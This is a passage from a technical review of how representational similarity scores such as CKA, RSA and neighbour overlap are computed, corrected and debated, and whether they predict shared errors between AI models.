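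Tieman and Markou found that pairs of models with higher compression scores shared fewer wrong answers. With accuracy and distance in meaning (measured with a separate text-embedding model) held fixed, the average rank correlation between compression score and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Distance in meaning predicted no reduction in shared wrong answers once they held the compression score fixed. Pairs with higher scores were also less often both wrong on the same question, whether or not their wrong answers matched (−0.200).

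A correlation of −0.216 is modest, leaving about 95% of the remaining variation in the rankings unexplained. It also depends on how well the embedding model captures meaning. The main analysis used MiniLM, which takes in only the first 256 tokens of a response. Two stronger embedding models narrowed the gap between the measures:

| Embedding model | Compression score, with meaning held fixed | Distance in meaning, without the score held fixed |
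|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | −0.216 | −0.019 |
| text-embedding-3-small | −0.128 | −0.093 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | −0.106 | −0.106 |

Both columns hold accuracy fixed. With the strongest results for meaning, in the last row, the two measures predict shared errors about equally well.

The choice of compression program matters too. With MiniLM, the correlation shrank to −0.070 when Tieman and Markou used gzip, and the interval then included zero. The shuffling correction matters even more, because with the raw compression distance the correlation changed sign, and pairs that were further apart shared slightly more wrong answers. A second version of the score, which subtracts each model's average level to isolate what is particular to a pair, was more consistent. Its correlations were between −0.21 and −0.28 with every compression program and embedding model they tried.

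To test whether the score is useful in practice, Tieman and Markou used it to rank all 501,942 groups of five models by diversity. They took the top 200 and let each group answer a question only when at least three members agreed. These groups gave 72.4 right answers and 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 71.6 right and 12.7 wrong for groups of similar accuracy.

The best model in a selected group gave 84.7 right answers per 100, so an operator who knew which model was best would get more right answers by using it alone. But that model would also be wrong about 15 times per 100. The group was wrong less often because it left about 16 questions unanswered, which helps only if someone else can handle them.

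Although the title refers to a "generative process", the method uses no activations. Tieman and Markou say that their score is not "recovered neural computation" and that it can reflect a model's weights, later training, prompting or sampling settings, so the result doesn't support CKA or any other internal metric. It does suggest that models have stable tendencies that appear in their ordinary writing and carry over to some of their mistakes. Some comparisons of outputs miss these tendencies. PhyloLM, which compares the first four characters of models' responses, did not predict a reduction in shared wrong answers among the 30 models on which Tieman and Markou could test it, unless they first removed each model's average level.

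### What output tests can miss

An output test covers only the inputs in the test, which researchers who favour internal metrics can raise as an objection. A similarity score has the same limit, but its inputs need no labels, so an operator can use far more of them, including real user requests.

The advantage of comparing activations matters most when joint failures are rare. When two models both answer correctly, their answers give little indication of where they might fail together, but their activations still differ. If those differences predicted shared errors, researchers could estimate the risk of joint failure from far fewer inputs.

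The format of a test can also distort its results. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for shared patterns in the errors of 24 models. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Rotating the options exposes this kind of preference, but removing the options can change the results more. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions in free-response form, all the models in the pool failed on the same 12.7% of them. When there are only four options, at least one model in a large pool will usually guess correctly, which hides this kind of shared failure.

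Output tests don't always need labels, however. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite. For example, they pair the claim that one number is smaller than another with the claim that it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this on the same pair share an error. The models must therefore accept the same false claim at least as often as they both accept a whole pair. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 out of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The method detects those 6 but misses the other 4, because without labels, a model that accepts only the false claim looks the same as one that accepts only the true claim. In experiments, Gorbett and colleagues used this method to detect between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' text answers, after correcting for a general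 tendency to say yes.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested whether activations contain information that a model's answer leaves out. Replacing the text answers with linear probes on the activations reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 versus 0.25).

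They also trained detectors on model activations to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best detector scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claim, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on datasets it had not seen. A detector given both models' activations did no better than one given a single model's, and an ordinary truth probe did better than either.

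## Whether the similarity scores can be trusted as measurements

Even if similar representations predict shared errors, a score that measures similarity badly won't help. Two networks with nothing in common can have a CKA of 0.9 when their layers are wide and the inputs are few, and one extreme input among a thousand can determine almost the entire score. Researchers have found good fixes for some of these faults, but others are unavoidable when a single number is used to compare two representations.

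### Too few inputs for the width

A metric's null baseline is the score it gives to two unrelated representations. Linear CKA's baseline is above zero because the diagonal of each model's table of dot products contains each input's product with itself, which is never negative and usually large. The two diagonals therefore match somewhat even if the rest of the tables are unrelated.

Suppose both layers have d units, and every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's dot product with itself is a sum of d squares, so it is about d. Its dot product with a different input is a sum of d products of unrelated numbers, which averages 0 and has an average square of d. With n inputs, each table has n diagonal entries and about n² others. Multiplying the matching entries of the two tables and adding the results gives about nd² from the diagonals and nothing,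 on average, from the rest. The squared norm of each table is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the rest. The baseline is therefore

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd^2 + n^2d} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

The baseline is 0.09 with 100 units and 1,000 inputs, but 0.91 with 2,000 units and 200 inputs. In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) give a nearly identical formula that also covers layers of different widths. They compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 units. By their formula, the baseline rises from 0.07 to 0.71 as the number of units increases across that range. An operator who compares a model with several possible checkers on the same 200 prompts would therefore tend to find the wider checkers more similar to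 it, regardless of what the checkers had learned.

The baseline differs from metric to metric. For unrelated random data with 100 units and 1,000 inputs, the approximate scores are:

| Metric | Null baseline |
|---|---|
| Procrustes similarity | 0.27 |
| Linear CKA | 0.09 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.01 |
| RSA (Pearson or Spearman) | 0 |

RSA doesn't have this baseline problem because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts the average distance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) proves that the baseline for neighbour overlap is k/(n−1), for k neighbours and n inputs. Layer width doesn't affect this baseline because every other input is equally likely to be a neighbour by chance.

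Real activations are less extreme than this random data, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. The participation ratio measures how many directions carry substantial variance:

$$\gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If d directions have equal variance, γ equals d. For the square layout of model X it is 2, and for model Y, which is three times as wide as it is tall, it is 1.22. Repeating the derivation with unequal variances gives a baseline of about γ/(n+γ). A layer of 4,096 units with a participation ratio of 50 would therefore have a baseline of 0.05 on 1,000 inputs, whereas its width alone would suggest 0.80.

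A layer's width is a poor guide to its participation ratio. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of some language models, while in others it takes hundreds. Two models of the same width can therefore have quite different baselines, so researchers have to estimate the baseline for each pair.

### Debiased CKA

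Since the bias comes from comparing each input with itself, the repair is to leave those comparisons out. Let K and L be the two tables of dot products with their diagonals set to zero, and let kᵢ and lᵢ be the sums of their rows. Debiased CKA replaces the usual sum of matching entries with

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij} + \frac{\sum_i k_i \sum_i l_i}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i\right]$$

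The first term of H uses only similarities between different inputs, and the other two centre the tables without restoring the diagonals. Debiased CKA is H(K, L) divided by the square root of H(K, K) × H(L, L). Identical representations still score 1, while unrelated ones score about 0 and sometimes slightly less. For models X and Y, compared on only four inputs, debiasing lowers CKA from 0.78 to 0.59.

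Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with fMRI and MEG brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA hardly changed. Debiased CKA fell to zero for the shuffled data, and for the correctly matched data it showed a small similarity in fMRI and none in MEG. A researcher who used ordinary CKA without the shuffled comparison could have reported that the networks resembled the brain in both types of recording.

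Debiased CKA has a bias of its own when researchers record only some of a system's units. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that the score is then too low, by a factor of roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{Q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{Q_Y}\right)}}$$

where Q is the number of units recorded in each system. For two perfectly aligned populations with a participation ratio of 300 and 200 recorded neurons each, the score would be about 0.40 instead of 1. This is mainly a problem for neuroscience, because anyone with access to an AI model's activations can record the whole layer. It returns if a researcher samples units to save memory.

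### Picking the best-matching layers

Researchers often summarise a grid of layer-by-layer scores by its highest score. More layers give more chances for a high score, so deeper models look more similar even if none of their layers are related. Two models with 2 layers each have 4 pairs of layers, and two with 128 layers each have 16,384. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 would be about one standard deviation above the average, and the highest of 16,384 about four. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it doesn't disappear. The average of best matches that Potter and colleagues use can be inflated in the same way, because each match is the highest score in its row or column.

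Debiasing each score does not solve this, because the maximum of many scores that average zero is still above zero. Gröger and colleagues instead calibrate the final number that the researcher intends to report:

1. Compute the grid of scores for models A and B and take its maximum (or whatever summary the researcher plans to use).
2. Shuffle the inputs in model B, so that A's activations for one picture line up with B's activations for another. Use the same shuffle for every layer of B.
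3. Recompute the grid and its maximum. Repeat with new shuffles, 200 times in their experiments.
4. Put the real maximum and the 200 shuffled ones in order, and take the 191st lowest of the 201 as the threshold τ. This corresponds to a 5% significance level.
5. Rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match remains 1:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

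Shuffling removes only the correspondence between the two models. It preserves each model's width, variances and extreme inputs, so the shuffled scores show what the same analysis would produce by chance. The method works for any metric with a known maximum. Using one shuffle for all of B's layers preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Calibrating each cell of the grid separately would not be enough, because about one in twenty unrelated cells would still exceed its threshold, and taking the maximum would select one of them.

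Calibration can reverse a ranking. Suppose a pair of wide models scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50, and a pair of narrow models scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.05. After calibration, the wide pair scores 0.20 and the narrow pair 0.26. In simulations with unrelated data, Gröger and colleagues found that calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and depth they tried, while real relationships remained detectable. When they applied the method to published evidence that larger models are more alike, the trend largely disappeared for CKA but not for neighbour overlap.

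Calibrating a similarity score by shuffling the inputs assumes that any input could be swapped with any other. If the inputs include several photographs of the same object, the researcher has to restrict the shuffling to respect those groups. A more basic limit is that shuffling tests only whether the two models' responses are related at all. Two image models that both separate bright pictures from dark ones will pass easily. A calibrated score above zero therefore shows that two models respond to the same inputs in related ways, but an operator needs to know far more than that about their errors.

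### Extreme inputs and directions

CKA multiplies one model's dot products between inputs by the other model's, so an input with very large activations counts for much more than the others. If two models respond to 1,000 inputs in completely unrelated ways, with activations of length 1 spread evenly over 100 directions, their CKA is about 0.09. Adding one input to which both models respond with activations of length 30 raises CKA to about 0.97, although their responses to the original 1,000 inputs are still unrelated. The new input's dot product with itself is 900 in each model, so it contributes 900 × 900 = 810,000 to the sum of products, whereas the other inputs' dot products with themselves contribute only about 1,000 in total.

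Debiasing solves this case by dropping the input's dot product with itself, but it does not help when several extreme inputs lie in the same direction, because their dot products with one another are also huge.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, used a debiased form of CKA to compare layers within very deep or wide image networks. Long runs of consecutive layers had almost identical representations by this measure. Most of the variance in those layers lay along a single direction, and a small group of images lay far out along it. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its starting weights. Removing the most extreme 10% of images from the comparison eliminated the blocks of similar layers in all three networks examined, and in one of them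 removing 1% was enough.

When one direction dominates both representations, CKA reduces to the squared cosine between the two models' dominant directions. Comparing the blue-background and white-background networks would therefore mostly measure how differently they respond to background colour. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a training penalty could remove the dominant direction without reducing the network's accuracy on new images, so the network did not need the feature that controlled the score.

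Language models have a related problem with individual units. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) describes units in the last layer that take extreme values for most inputs, and traces them to a tendency to predict common words. Estimates of how much these units matter vary. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most variable unit accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five for about 19%. CKA squares the variances, which gives high-variance directions disproportionate weight. If the variance outside one direction is spread evenly over 100 others, that direction supplies about half of the squared total when it has 9% of the variance, and 99% when it has 50%.

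Some researchers remove the largest components before measuring similarity. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five most variable units before computing CKA, and *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) removes leading directions before RSA to check whether a few of them are responsible for the result. This is a useful check but a poor default, because large directions can carry information that both models use, which is why CKA gives them more weight. If removing five units changes the score greatly, the score depended on those units, but the researcher still has to find out what they do.

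### Changing CKA while behaviour stays the same

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving a group of inputs can lower CKA as far as one likes without changing a network's outputs. Take model X, with its four inputs at the corners of a square, and add a third unit that is always 0. Then make a copy in which the third unit equals t for inputs a and d, which are diagonally opposite, and stays at 0 for the other two. If neither readout uses the third unit, the two networks give identical outputs, but their CKA is

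$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+t^4/32}}$$

The similarity score is 0.82 when t is 2, 0.33 when t is 4, and 0.06 when t is 10. As t grows, more of the copy's variance comes from the difference between the inputs that moved and those that did not. This difference is absent from model X, so the two tables of dot products become less similar.

Davari and colleagues proved a general version. Move some of the inputs a long way in any one direction, and let q be the share left in place, where q is at most one half. As the distance grows, the linear CKA between the original and the altered representation approaches

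$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the unmoved inputs}\|^2}{\text{mean squared length of all inputs}}\cdot\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where the means and the participation ratio γ come from the original, centred representation. In the example, the unmoved inputs b and c average to zero, so CKA approaches 0. If c and d had moved instead, it would approach 0.71, because model X already separates them from a and b. The score therefore depends on whether the shift happens to follow a distinction that the original model makes, even when the readout ignores the shift.

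They then tried this on a trained network, using its last hidden layer's activations for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they moved one class's activations in a direction that kept the classes separable, CKA quickly fell to nearly 0, though a single linear classifier could still label both the original and moved activations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving only one image's activations also lowered CKA greatly, but it took a much larger move.

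Davari and colleagues also retrained a network so that the CKA scores between its layers matched a grid they chose, while a second training term kept its outputs close to the original ones. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and could produce grids that resembled a Christmas tree and a goblin. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% when all the linear CKA scores were pushed up and 85.4% when they were pushed down. The training objective didn't specify how the network should change its scores, but in the version they examined, training had moved part of one class far away from the rest, much as the theorem suggests.

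The retraining experiment is weaker evidence about shared failure than the third-unit example, where the outputs are identical by construction, because two networks can be equally accurate and make different errors. The experiment also compared layers within one network, not two separate models. Davari and colleagues add that some of the changes they studied may be rare in practice. They worry most about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, and many models an operator might want to pair fit that description. A developer who wanted to advertise a model as different from its competitors could train it for a low CKA, and the score alone would not reveal this.

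Training for a high similarity score can also fail to make representations more similar on new data. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, trained a network on recordings of people's brain activity, adding a term that rewarded high CKA between different people. As they raised the weight of that term from 0 to 30, agreement on held-out data, measured by RSA, fell from 0.153 to 0.135.

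### Which inputs the researcher compares

A similarity score describes two models on a particular set of inputs, and the score can change on another set. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, measured this with 64 vision models and 23 sets of images. Pairs of models with a very high or very low average CKA tended to have consistent scores across the sets, while pairs in the middle varied most. An operator would most want a reliable score for these middle pairs, because rejecting a near-copy doesn't require a precise one.

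The models' training objectives affected how well similarity rankings carried over from one set of images to another. If one pair of self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, was more alike than another pair on one set, the same was usually true on other sets. This was true less often for models trained to classify images or to match them with text. Architecture and size had much less effect.

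Part of the explanation is that inputs resemble each other before any model processes them. Two photographs of blue sky have similar pixels, and the early layers of almost any network will give them similar activations. Davari and colleagues found relatively high CKA between the early layers of a network trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels, and one not trained at all.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. CKA between the two networks' first layers, measured on 20 photographs, was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between a trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images. With so few photographs, the width bias may have raised both scores, but it would not by itself explain why the random pair scored higher.

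Their repair is to subtract whatever part of each model's table the inputs alone can explain. If K₀ is the table of similarities between the raw inputs, they replace each model's table K with

$$K - \alpha K_0, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\langle K_0, K\rangle}{\langle K_0, K_0\rangle}$$

and compute CKA on what remains, after a small adjustment that keeps the result a valid table of similarities. The random pair's score then fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which is the order one would expect.

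The correction worked best in early layers. Cui and colleagues tested whether pairs of trained networks scored clearly above pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 trained pairs did so under corrected CKA, compared with either none or 28% under ordinary CKA, depending on how the random networks were made. From the fifth block onward, at most 4% did so under corrected CKA. The trained networks had learned from different datasets, so their later layers may really have been dissimilar. But the test provides little evidence that the correction helps near the readout, where a similarity score would be most relevant to errors.

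Permutation calibration does not remove similarity that comes only from the pixels. Shuffling breaks the link between a picture's pixels and model B's activations, so this similarity disappears from the shuffled scores but remains in the real one. Two random networks could therefore have a high calibrated score.

Comparing models on inputs from many categories can also hide differences between them. Suppose a researcher compares two models on a large set of images from ten equally common categories. In both models, half the variance separates the categories and is spread evenly over nine directions. The other half distinguishes individual images within a category and is spread evenly over 100 directions. If the models agree completely about the categories and not at all about the individual images, CKA is still about 0.92, because it weights each direction by its squared variance, which is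 much larger in the nine category directions. On images from a single category, the same two models would score about 0.

Entrants in a 2026 challenge run by Re-Align, a workshop on comparing representations, exploited this effect. One track asked them to choose 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would have the lowest average CKA. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, one of the entries the organisers highlighted, argues for choosing images from a narrow range, because all of these models can tell dogs from cars and furniture, and a varied set therefore makes them look alike.

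*Dogs aren't Cars*, which describes winning entries to the challenge, found that restricting the images to dog breeds exposed disagreement between architectures. It also reports that the smallest models were the most alike on ordinary images, and suggests that they lack the capacity to represent much beyond the categories. Small networks may also have similar designs, which could produce the same pattern. Either way, a high CKA on varied images may show little more than that both models are competent at the same broad task. An operator worried about models confusing similar breeds, or similar diseases, would need to compare them on inputs that differ in those ways.

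### Which metric and which preprocessing

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same models and inputs by choosing different metrics. Ding and colleagues point out that widely used metrics disagree about whether networks that differ only in their starting weights learn similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues found much better agreement among linear CKA, CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, and RSA, whose average scores were highly correlated across pairs of models. But all three compare tables of relations between inputs, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among metrics built on different principles would be.

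Preprocessing can change which models look unusual. Bangachev and colleagues computed neighbour overlap both on ordinary activations and on features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that re-express each activation using only a few active features. Overlap was usually higher with the sparse features, especially between models that handle different kinds of data. The MAE family of vision models had seemed surprisingly unlike the others, but most of that difference disappeared with the sparse features. An operator looking for an unusual partner model might have chosen an MAE model from the original scores but rejected it after seeing the new ones.

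Each metric also ignores some changes by design, so an unchanged score can be misleading. Notaro and colleagues shifted each person's brain recordings to a common reference point, a standard step in this kind of research. Before the shift, a classifier could identify which of 19 people a recording came from with 96% accuracy, but afterwards it did no better than chance. RSA gave the same result before and after because the shift doesn't affect the distance measure they used. The unchanged score therefore gave no information about whether the shift had made people's brain activity more alike.

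Davari and colleagues recommend using several metrics and relating each result to the kind of similarity its metric measures. This helps if the researcher chooses the metrics, layers and inputs in advance. Trying many combinations and reporting the one that makes two models look most different biases the comparison, just as reporting only the best-matching layers does.

### Which faults can be repaired

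Researchers can correct for width and for the choice of layers because "no relationship" has a precise meaning, and shuffling the inputs shows what scores it produces. Extreme inputs and pixel similarity are harder to correct for, because researchers must judge which parts of a representation should count, and the answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. Two models can be alike on one kind of input and different on another, so a score's dependence on the comparison inputs is not an error. The best a researcher can do is choose inputs that resemble the intended use and report what they were.

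A single similarity score loses information about how two representations differ, and no correction can prevent this. Any formula that reduces two tables of dot products or distances to one score must weight the differences between them. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, but a model's errors depend on the directions its readout uses. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call measuring representational similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is not clear which aspects of a representation a score should capture.

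The two models that agree only about categories have a CKA of 0.92. A model and an exact copy of it also have a CKA of 0.92 if the copy is given one extra direction that its readout ignores, with about 8% as much variance as all its other directions combined. The first two models may well mislabel different dogs, while the model and its copy make all the same mistakes.

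## Whether models' representations are converging

If representations become more alike as models improve, and if similar representations lead to shared errors, then models in each new generation will catch a smaller share of each other's mistakes. Researchers broadly agree that some kind of similarity grows with capability, but they disagree about which kind, and different kinds would affect errors differently.

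### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues found that neighbour overlap rose with capability, both among vision models and between vision and language models. Most of the later dispute is about the comparison between vision and language, for which they used 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. For each picture-caption pair, they counted how many of its ten nearest captions belonged to its ten nearest pictures. For each pair of models, they reported the score from the best-matching pair of layers.

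The highest score was about 0.16, a weak resemblance but well above chance. At that score, an item has on average 1.6 of its ten neighbours in common, whereas two unrelated models would share about 0.1 neighbours at any one pair of layers.

### Agreeing on neighbours but not on distances

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models, and calibrated each score by shuffling the inputs. For each metric, they then measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' capability:

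| Metric | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

SVCCA also lost its apparent trend. Gröger and colleagues tested whether the models at least agree on the distances between nearby inputs, using CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which gives weight only to small distances. After calibration, it showed no alignment. They therefore proposed the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, because two models with the same distances must have the same neighbours, but the reverse does not hold.

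A small example shows how two models can agree on who is near whom but not on how near. Suppose they place four pictures along a line:

| Picture | Position in model P | Position in model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0 | 0 |
| Wolf | 2 | 4 |
| Kettle | 10 | 10 |
| Teapot | 12 | 14 |

For each picture, the other three are in the same order of distance in both models, so neighbour overlap is perfect. But the husky and the wolf are twice as far apart in Q as in P. Suppose that blurring a photograph moves its representation by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and that each readout's boundary is halfway between husky and wolf. P then labels about 16% of blurred huskies as wolves, and Q only about 2%. Neighbour order can help predict which confusions are likely, but how often they happen also depends on the distances.

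### Weaker and stronger criteria

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that researchers reach conflicting conclusions partly because some tests demand more than others. They define a criterion as a test that compares one kind of relation among the inputs and accepts two models if that relation agrees closely enough. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The main ones, from weakest to strongest, are:

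| What must match | A metric that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Which k inputs are nearest to each input | Neighbour overlap |
| The order of all other inputs by distance from each input | None of the main metrics |
| The order of all the distances between inputs | RSA with Euclidean distances and Spearman correlation |
| All the distances, apart from a common scale | Linear CKA |
| All the distances exactly | Procrustes distance without normalisation |

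Models P and Q match on the first three rows and differ on the last two. The full ordering of the criteria is a *lattice*, which branches because some criteria are neither stronger nor weaker than others. Shi and colleagues' *Lattice Representation Hypothesis* describes what two models share by the full set of criteria they pass. The idealised proof by Huh and colleagues concerns the bottom row of the table, while their main evidence concerns the top row.

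Real vision and language models differ by more than P and Q do. If two models had all their distances in the same order, a rising curve could convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues fitted such curves to 136 pairs of models. Compared with a straight line, the best curve typically explained only another 0.04% to 0.12% of the mismatch, depending on the layer. The models' distances therefore differ in order as well as in size.

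Shi and colleagues show that more training data does not always bring distances into agreement. They trained pairs of linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. With ordinary gradient descent, no pair agreed on CKA within the chosen tolerance, however much data they used. When they added weight decay, pairs agreed reliably once there was enough data.

### Whether calibration removed a real trend

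Shi and colleagues also dispute the loss of the CKA trend. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score in each grid of layers, but CKA's chance level differs from layer to layer, and it is higher where more directions carry substantial variance. The threshold for the maximum therefore tends to follow the layers with the highest chance level, even if the best match came from other layers. Invented numbers show how this can reverse a trend:

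| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA, found at a middle layer | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Threshold at that layer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threshold for the maximum over all layers | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Calibrated score at the middle layer | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Calibrated maximum | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The larger model matches better at the middle layer, but its calibrated maximum is lower because some other layer has a high chance level.

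In four families of language models, Shi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted in Pythia, the one family whose raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When the paper compared a middle layer or the last layer instead of taking the maximum, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any family. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question. The size of a calibrated maximum is therefore a poor basis for comparing small models with large ones.

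Their explanation has some gaps. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They also predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88.

Even the neighbour trend, which both groups accept, depends on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations before scaling every representation to the same length. When Shi and colleagues left out the clipping, the BLOOMZ trend at a middle layer changed from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. A few extreme activations can determine whether larger models look more or less alike.

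### Structure and geometry

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. To separate the two, the paper uses a global measure that ignores distances, based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the least total length. The tree depends only on the order of the link lengths, since it can be built by adding links from shortest to longest and skipping any that would close a loop. With n inputs, each model's tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both trees.

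Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, tree overlap generally rose with model size, even after calibration. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You and colleagues then required the lengths of the shared links to match as well, by giving each link the weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where d_X and d_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and a smaller τ is stricter. They did the same for the links between shared neighbours:

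| τ | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores must fall as τ shrinks. At τ = 0.1, even a link whose lengths differ by 10% gets a weight of only 0.39. The increase with model size also flattened at both scales, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge much more on structure (which inputs are linked) than on geometry (how long the links are), both globally and locally.

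Shi and colleagues reply that the tree is less global than it looks, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. That link is the shortest one touching the input, so the input is still unconnected when the link is considered, and adding it cannot close a loop. These links make up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that vision and language models share. The models share more of the remaining links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this excess grows with model size. The evidence for a global trend therefore mostly repeats the evidence for the nearest-neighbour trend.

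### Coarse and fine neighbours

In a set of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may include anything roughly similar, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures to choose from, a vision model might pick cars in the same pose, while a language model picks captions about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by searching for neighbours in larger sets. With 15 million pictures, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap stayed stable when the list of neighbours was kept at 1% of the set. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

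Koepke and colleagues also added newer language models to the original comparison. When they measured performance with tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' overlap with vision models levelled off. The earlier trend partly continued when they used measures closer to text prediction.

Shi and colleagues answer that comparing ten nearest neighbours is a finer test when the set is larger, so at least part of the collapse in overlap reflects the change of scale. This is compatible with the conclusion about coarse structure, since vision and language models fail the finer test. The overlap also falls at different rates for different kinds of model pairs. The reported slopes imply that making the set ten times larger leaves about 98% of the overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random seeds, 62% between vision models and 27% between vision and language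 models. Unrelated models would keep 10%.

An operator would usually pair two language models, so the disagreement between vision and language models may matter little. When Koepke and colleagues gave six language models descriptions of pictures from the same category, the models ranked the distances between the descriptions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Language models can converge little further on inputs like these. But the descriptions were of ordinary objects, and the result may not extend to questions that language models get wrong.

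### Which differences count

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that "models are converging" is neither true nor false until someone states which transformations leave a representation essentially the same. If any invertible linear transformation is allowed, sufficiently wide layers will match regardless of what they have learned, as the theorem by Kornblith and colleagues implies. If only rotations, reflections and shifts are allowed, models with different designs will almost never match. Most tests fall between these two cases, but only because of what the chosen metric happens to ignore. The answer also depends on which inputs are used for the comparison. Bangachev and colleagues also note that researchers have not agreed on what the representations are supposed to be converging to.

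The ordering of criteria answers much of this objection, because each criterion specifies what has to match, but it does not show which criterion matters for errors. If two models' representations differ only by a stretch, a linear readout can compensate for it, so the models may fail a strict criterion and still make identical mistakes.

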